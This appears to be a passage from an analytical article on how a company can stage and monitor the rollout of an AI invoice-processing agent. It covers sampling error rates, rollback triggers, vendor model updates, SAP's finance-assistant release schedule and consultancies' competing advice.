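Suppose 20 of the fictional company's 10,000 monthly documents are credit notes, which reduce what the company owes a supplier. A random sample of 600 documents would contain about one credit note, with a 30% chance of containing none. If the agent treats a $4,000 credit note as an invoice, the books overstate what the company owes by $8,000. Making this mistake on half the credit notes would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate, but it would overstate what the company owes by $80,000 a month.

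Credit notes therefore need their own sample. By the same formula, the company needs about 60 credit notes with no errors, or three months' worth, to claim that the agent gets fewer than 5% of them wrong. To claim under 1%, it needs 300, or 15 months' worth. It can use old credit notes from its archive if suppliers still use the same layouts. Until it has enough, a fixed rule sends every credit note to a clerk.

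Sampling can't set an upper limit on how much fraud to expect, because fraudsters choose which documents to send, so the company has to write its own test cases for hidden instructions and altered duplicates.

### Releasing by supplier and by amount

A limit on suppliers restricts the agent to invoice layouts that the shadow run has covered, and a limit on amounts caps the cost of each mistake. The fictional company uses both. Each month, its 40 familiar suppliers send about 1,200 invoices for less than $500 each. If the agent gets 0.3% of them wrong, it makes about four errors a month, on invoices worth less than $2,000 in total.

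The limited release should run through at least one month-end, and preferably a quarter-end, because billing patterns may differ then from those mid-month. Before the wider release, the company needs a new sample drawn only from the 7,200 monthly invoices it plans to add. If it sampled from all 8,400, about 86 of its 600 checks would go to small invoices from suppliers it had already tested.

### When to move back

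A company should write its rules for moving a process back to its earlier class before it releases the agent, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. COSO recommends explicit triggers for retraining, reconfiguring or rolling back a system, and a playbook that matches common failures to agreed responses. COSO also suggests what to measure, such as reversals, overrides and the age of exceptions, but sets no limits, so the ones below are invented.

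| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 40 or more in a month, against a usual 25 | Return to the limited release |
| Overrides | Clerks change over 10% of the agent's proposals for a supplier | Clerks approve that supplier's invoices |
| Queue age | Any exception waits more than five working days | Stop widening the release and add reviewers |
| Model or prompt | Any change | Clerks approve postings until the new version passes its tests |
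| Document format | A supplier's layout changes | Clerks approve the next 20 invoices in the new layout |

The reversal trigger is set high enough that chance alone would rarely set it off. If the agent's average stays at 25 reversals a month, fewer than one month in 100 would have 40 or more. But staff can reverse only the errors they find, and they may find them weeks later, so the company also needs its monthly random sample. In COSO's sales forecast example, the model is retrained or rolled back when its forecasts miss by more than the tolerance for two periods in a row. Waiting for a second period avoids some false alarms, but an agent that posts 8,400 invoices a month would post another 8,400 before the company acted.

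Queue age needs a different response because moving the process back gives the clerks more work. Approving all 8,400 invoices at two minutes each takes 280 hours a month. If the clerks are already behind, the exceptions would wait even longer. Moving back one supplier or one layout is often enough, and a company that has cut its accounts staff doesn't have enough people to do more.

Twenty invoices can be enough to reveal a problem with a new layout, because such a problem tends to cause errors on most invoices that use it. If the agent would misread even half of them, the chance of 20 correct results in a row is about one in a million. Twenty clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 14%, so rarer errors may remain. For its invoice-extraction example, COSO pairs human review of new templates with monthly accuracy sampling, which can find those errors later.

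### When the vendor changes the model

In COSO's case about scanned contracts, the legal team undid its vendor's text-recognition update within 24 hours after quarterly monitoring flagged a problem. COSO doesn't say when the update went live, so we don't know how long the fault was present. If the fictional company checked its agent once a quarter, about 30,000 invoices could go through before anyone noticed a bad update. With a weekly check, about 2,500 could.

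A quick rollback also depends on the vendor keeping the old version available. Many customers share a hosted model, and the vendor may replace it. The company should ask for three things in its contract: notice of each update, a version name that it can log, and a period in which it can stay on the old version. If the vendor refuses but still supplies a version name, the software around the agent can at least check the name at the start of each run. When the name changes, the software can send postings to clerks, which moves the process back a class in place of a rollback.

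Testing an update takes less work than testing a new agent, because the old version provides a comparison. The company runs 600 past invoices through both versions. If all the answers match, the versions probably differ on fewer than 0.5% of such invoices, which would limit any increase in the error rate to about half a percentage point. If they differ on 12, a person needs to check only those 12. The control owner then signs off on the change, and the new version goes through a limited release.

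A smaller test can run every night. With 50 past invoices whose right answers the company knows, it would have a more than 99% chance of detecting a fault that affects one invoice in ten. It would have about a 60% chance of missing a fault that affects one in a hundred. Running the same 50 invoices again the next night wouldn't help, so the company should replace some of them every week.

Changes that the company makes itself need the same treatment. COSO wants prompts to have a version history, an approval workflow and a rollback plan. If an analyst added the line "if unsure, use the account from the supplier's last invoice", the work would go faster, but the system would also repeat any earlier mistake. Changing models is just as easy. According to *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action* (Taylor, 2026), SAP's tool for building agents offers more than 70 models, so a customer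 can switch to a cheaper one without any action by the vendor.

### What SAP released, and in what order

Vendors' release dates also affect the order in which a company can adopt these functions. As of May 2026, SAP planned to make four finance assistants generally available in the second quarter and its Governance Assistant, which tests controls, in the fourth. ERP Today's *SAP’s Autonomous Finance Push Turns CFO Attention to Governance* warned that finance chiefs might have to evaluate the execution assistants before the full governance layer existed.

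The Accounts Receivable Assistant arrived on time, but the other three were each at least partly delayed beyond the second quarter. The table combines SAP's plan with the status SAPinsider reported in the summer.

| Assistant | Plan in May 2026 | Status in the summer |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts Receivable | Second quarter | Released on 31 May |
| Tax and Compliance | Second quarter | Planned for 30 July |
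| Billing | Second quarter | One agent released in April, another planned for 30 July |
| Financial Closing | Second quarter | Orchestration agent planned for 30 September, in the public cloud only |
| Governance | Fourth quarter | Still planned for the fourth quarter |

The term "released" also needs checking, because SAP (2026) lists the April billing agent as a beta in its second-quarter highlights. The only generally available finance feature listed with it is a copilot, since it lets staff query local business data in ordinary language. SAPinsider cites a date in the first quarter of 2027 for accruals, which SAP had promised as part of the Financial Closing Assistant. SAP's support note *Accounting Accruals Agent is still in development* gives no exact date.

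On 1 December SAP's Japanese subsidiary announced that it was starting a phased general release of its standard agents, according to Mynavi News' *SAPジャパン、基幹業務向けAIエージェントの提供を開始* (2026). The article names assistants for financial consolidation, sourcing and supplier management, but not the Governance Assistant. This doesn't establish a delay, because the article gives only examples and SAP still had until the end of the month to meet its plan. Buyers may confuse the Governance Assistant, which tests finance controls, with the *AI* Governance Assistant that SAP announced at its TechEd conference, which helps customers comply with the EU AI Act.

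ERP Today's objection was right about the order, though delays shortened the gap for some assistants. A customer that adopted the Accounts Receivable Assistant on 31 May would wait between four and seven months for the Governance Assistant, if SAP kept to the fourth quarter. For the closing agent, the wait would be three months at most. A company can also control an agent without the Governance Assistant, using its own permissions, limits and samples. A tool that automates control testing is itself an AI feature, so a company that waited for it would still need a baseline and a shadow run before relying on it.

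Another SAP release could change the risk of an invoice agent even if the agent stays the same. Taylor reports that SAP Pay, launched in October, can execute supplier payments automatically once an invoice is approved. If a successful match counts as approval, a clerk may no longer have days to reverse a wrong posting before payment. The fictional company would then have to treat the match as the release of the payment and repeat its tests to account for the cost of a wrong payment.

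### What named companies report

Results from other companies would help a buyer decide how fast to move. SAP has published several, but none concerns supplier invoices.

| Company | Use of AI | Result, as SAP reports it |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | Joule in finance, HR and procurement | 20% productivity gain |
| Bosch Digital | Writing and testing software | 20% rise in developers' productivity |
| Aeropuertos Argentina | Agent that organises winter work at airports | Direct costs down 16%, administrative effort down 90% |
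| LC Waikiki | Agent for leave requests and payroll queries | HR process times cut by 40% to 60% |

SAP sells the software and doesn't explain who took these measurements or how. Finance and procurement customers at its October conference provided even less evidence. According to SAP (2026), Novartis has launched a pilot of a sourcing assistant, and Nestlé's representative described what the Accounts Receivable Assistant can do, but neither gave a figure. None of these companies reports an error rate from before and after the change, or says that it moved a process back. A vendor has little reason to publish reversals, so their absence is weak evidence that they are rare.

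The Argentine case is the most relevant to a change of class. The airport operator defines the safety thresholds, service levels and playbooks, and the agent applies them. A 90% fall in administrative effort is plausible for work of that kind, but a company copying the design would need to know how often the agent sent a crew to the wrong runway.

### Whether to take the classes in order

Forrester advises companies to expand advisory agents now, require full traceability when agents act under supervision, and delay autonomous execution until they can prove who owns the exceptions, what audit evidence exists and how to roll back. It recommends setting the degree of autonomy separately for each class of transaction. It also argues that companies can't safely automate a process they can't standardise.

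By contrast, the consultancy Bain & Company wants companies to redesign core processes around agents instead of attaching agents to existing workflows. It warns that companies that wait may pay to rework a process twice, once when they migrate their ERP system and again when they add AI. It reports that leaders who have scaled AI across workflows are gaining 10% to 25% in EBITDA, a measure of operating profit. This doesn't show that AI caused the gain, since well-run companies may also be the first to scale AI. Bain also sells advice on scaling AI. Still, its advice is more cautious than a direct jump to autonomy, because it includes guardrails and auditability and recommends starting with three to five use cases.

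A copilot stage is weaker preparation for an agent than Forrester's order suggests. The share of drafts that clerks accept is a poor measure of how good the drafts are. A shadow run measures this better because the clerks work without seeing the AI's answer. The earlier classes do give clerks practice. Clerks who have corrected an AI's drafts for six months know which suppliers it misreads, and they can take the work back when a model change goes wrong.

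The fictional company could reasonably skip the copilot for tasks such as sorting incoming documents into invoices, statements and reminders. An error does little harm, the next person to open the document notices it, and a few days' mail provides 600 test cases. Where a supplier sends structured electronic invoices with order numbers, plain rules can post them without a model.

Changes to bank details are the opposite case. The company makes about 30 a month, so it would take more than eight years to collect the 3,000 clean cases needed to support a claim of an error rate under 0.1%. By then the model and the fraudsters' methods would have changed many times, so the phone call to the supplier should stay.
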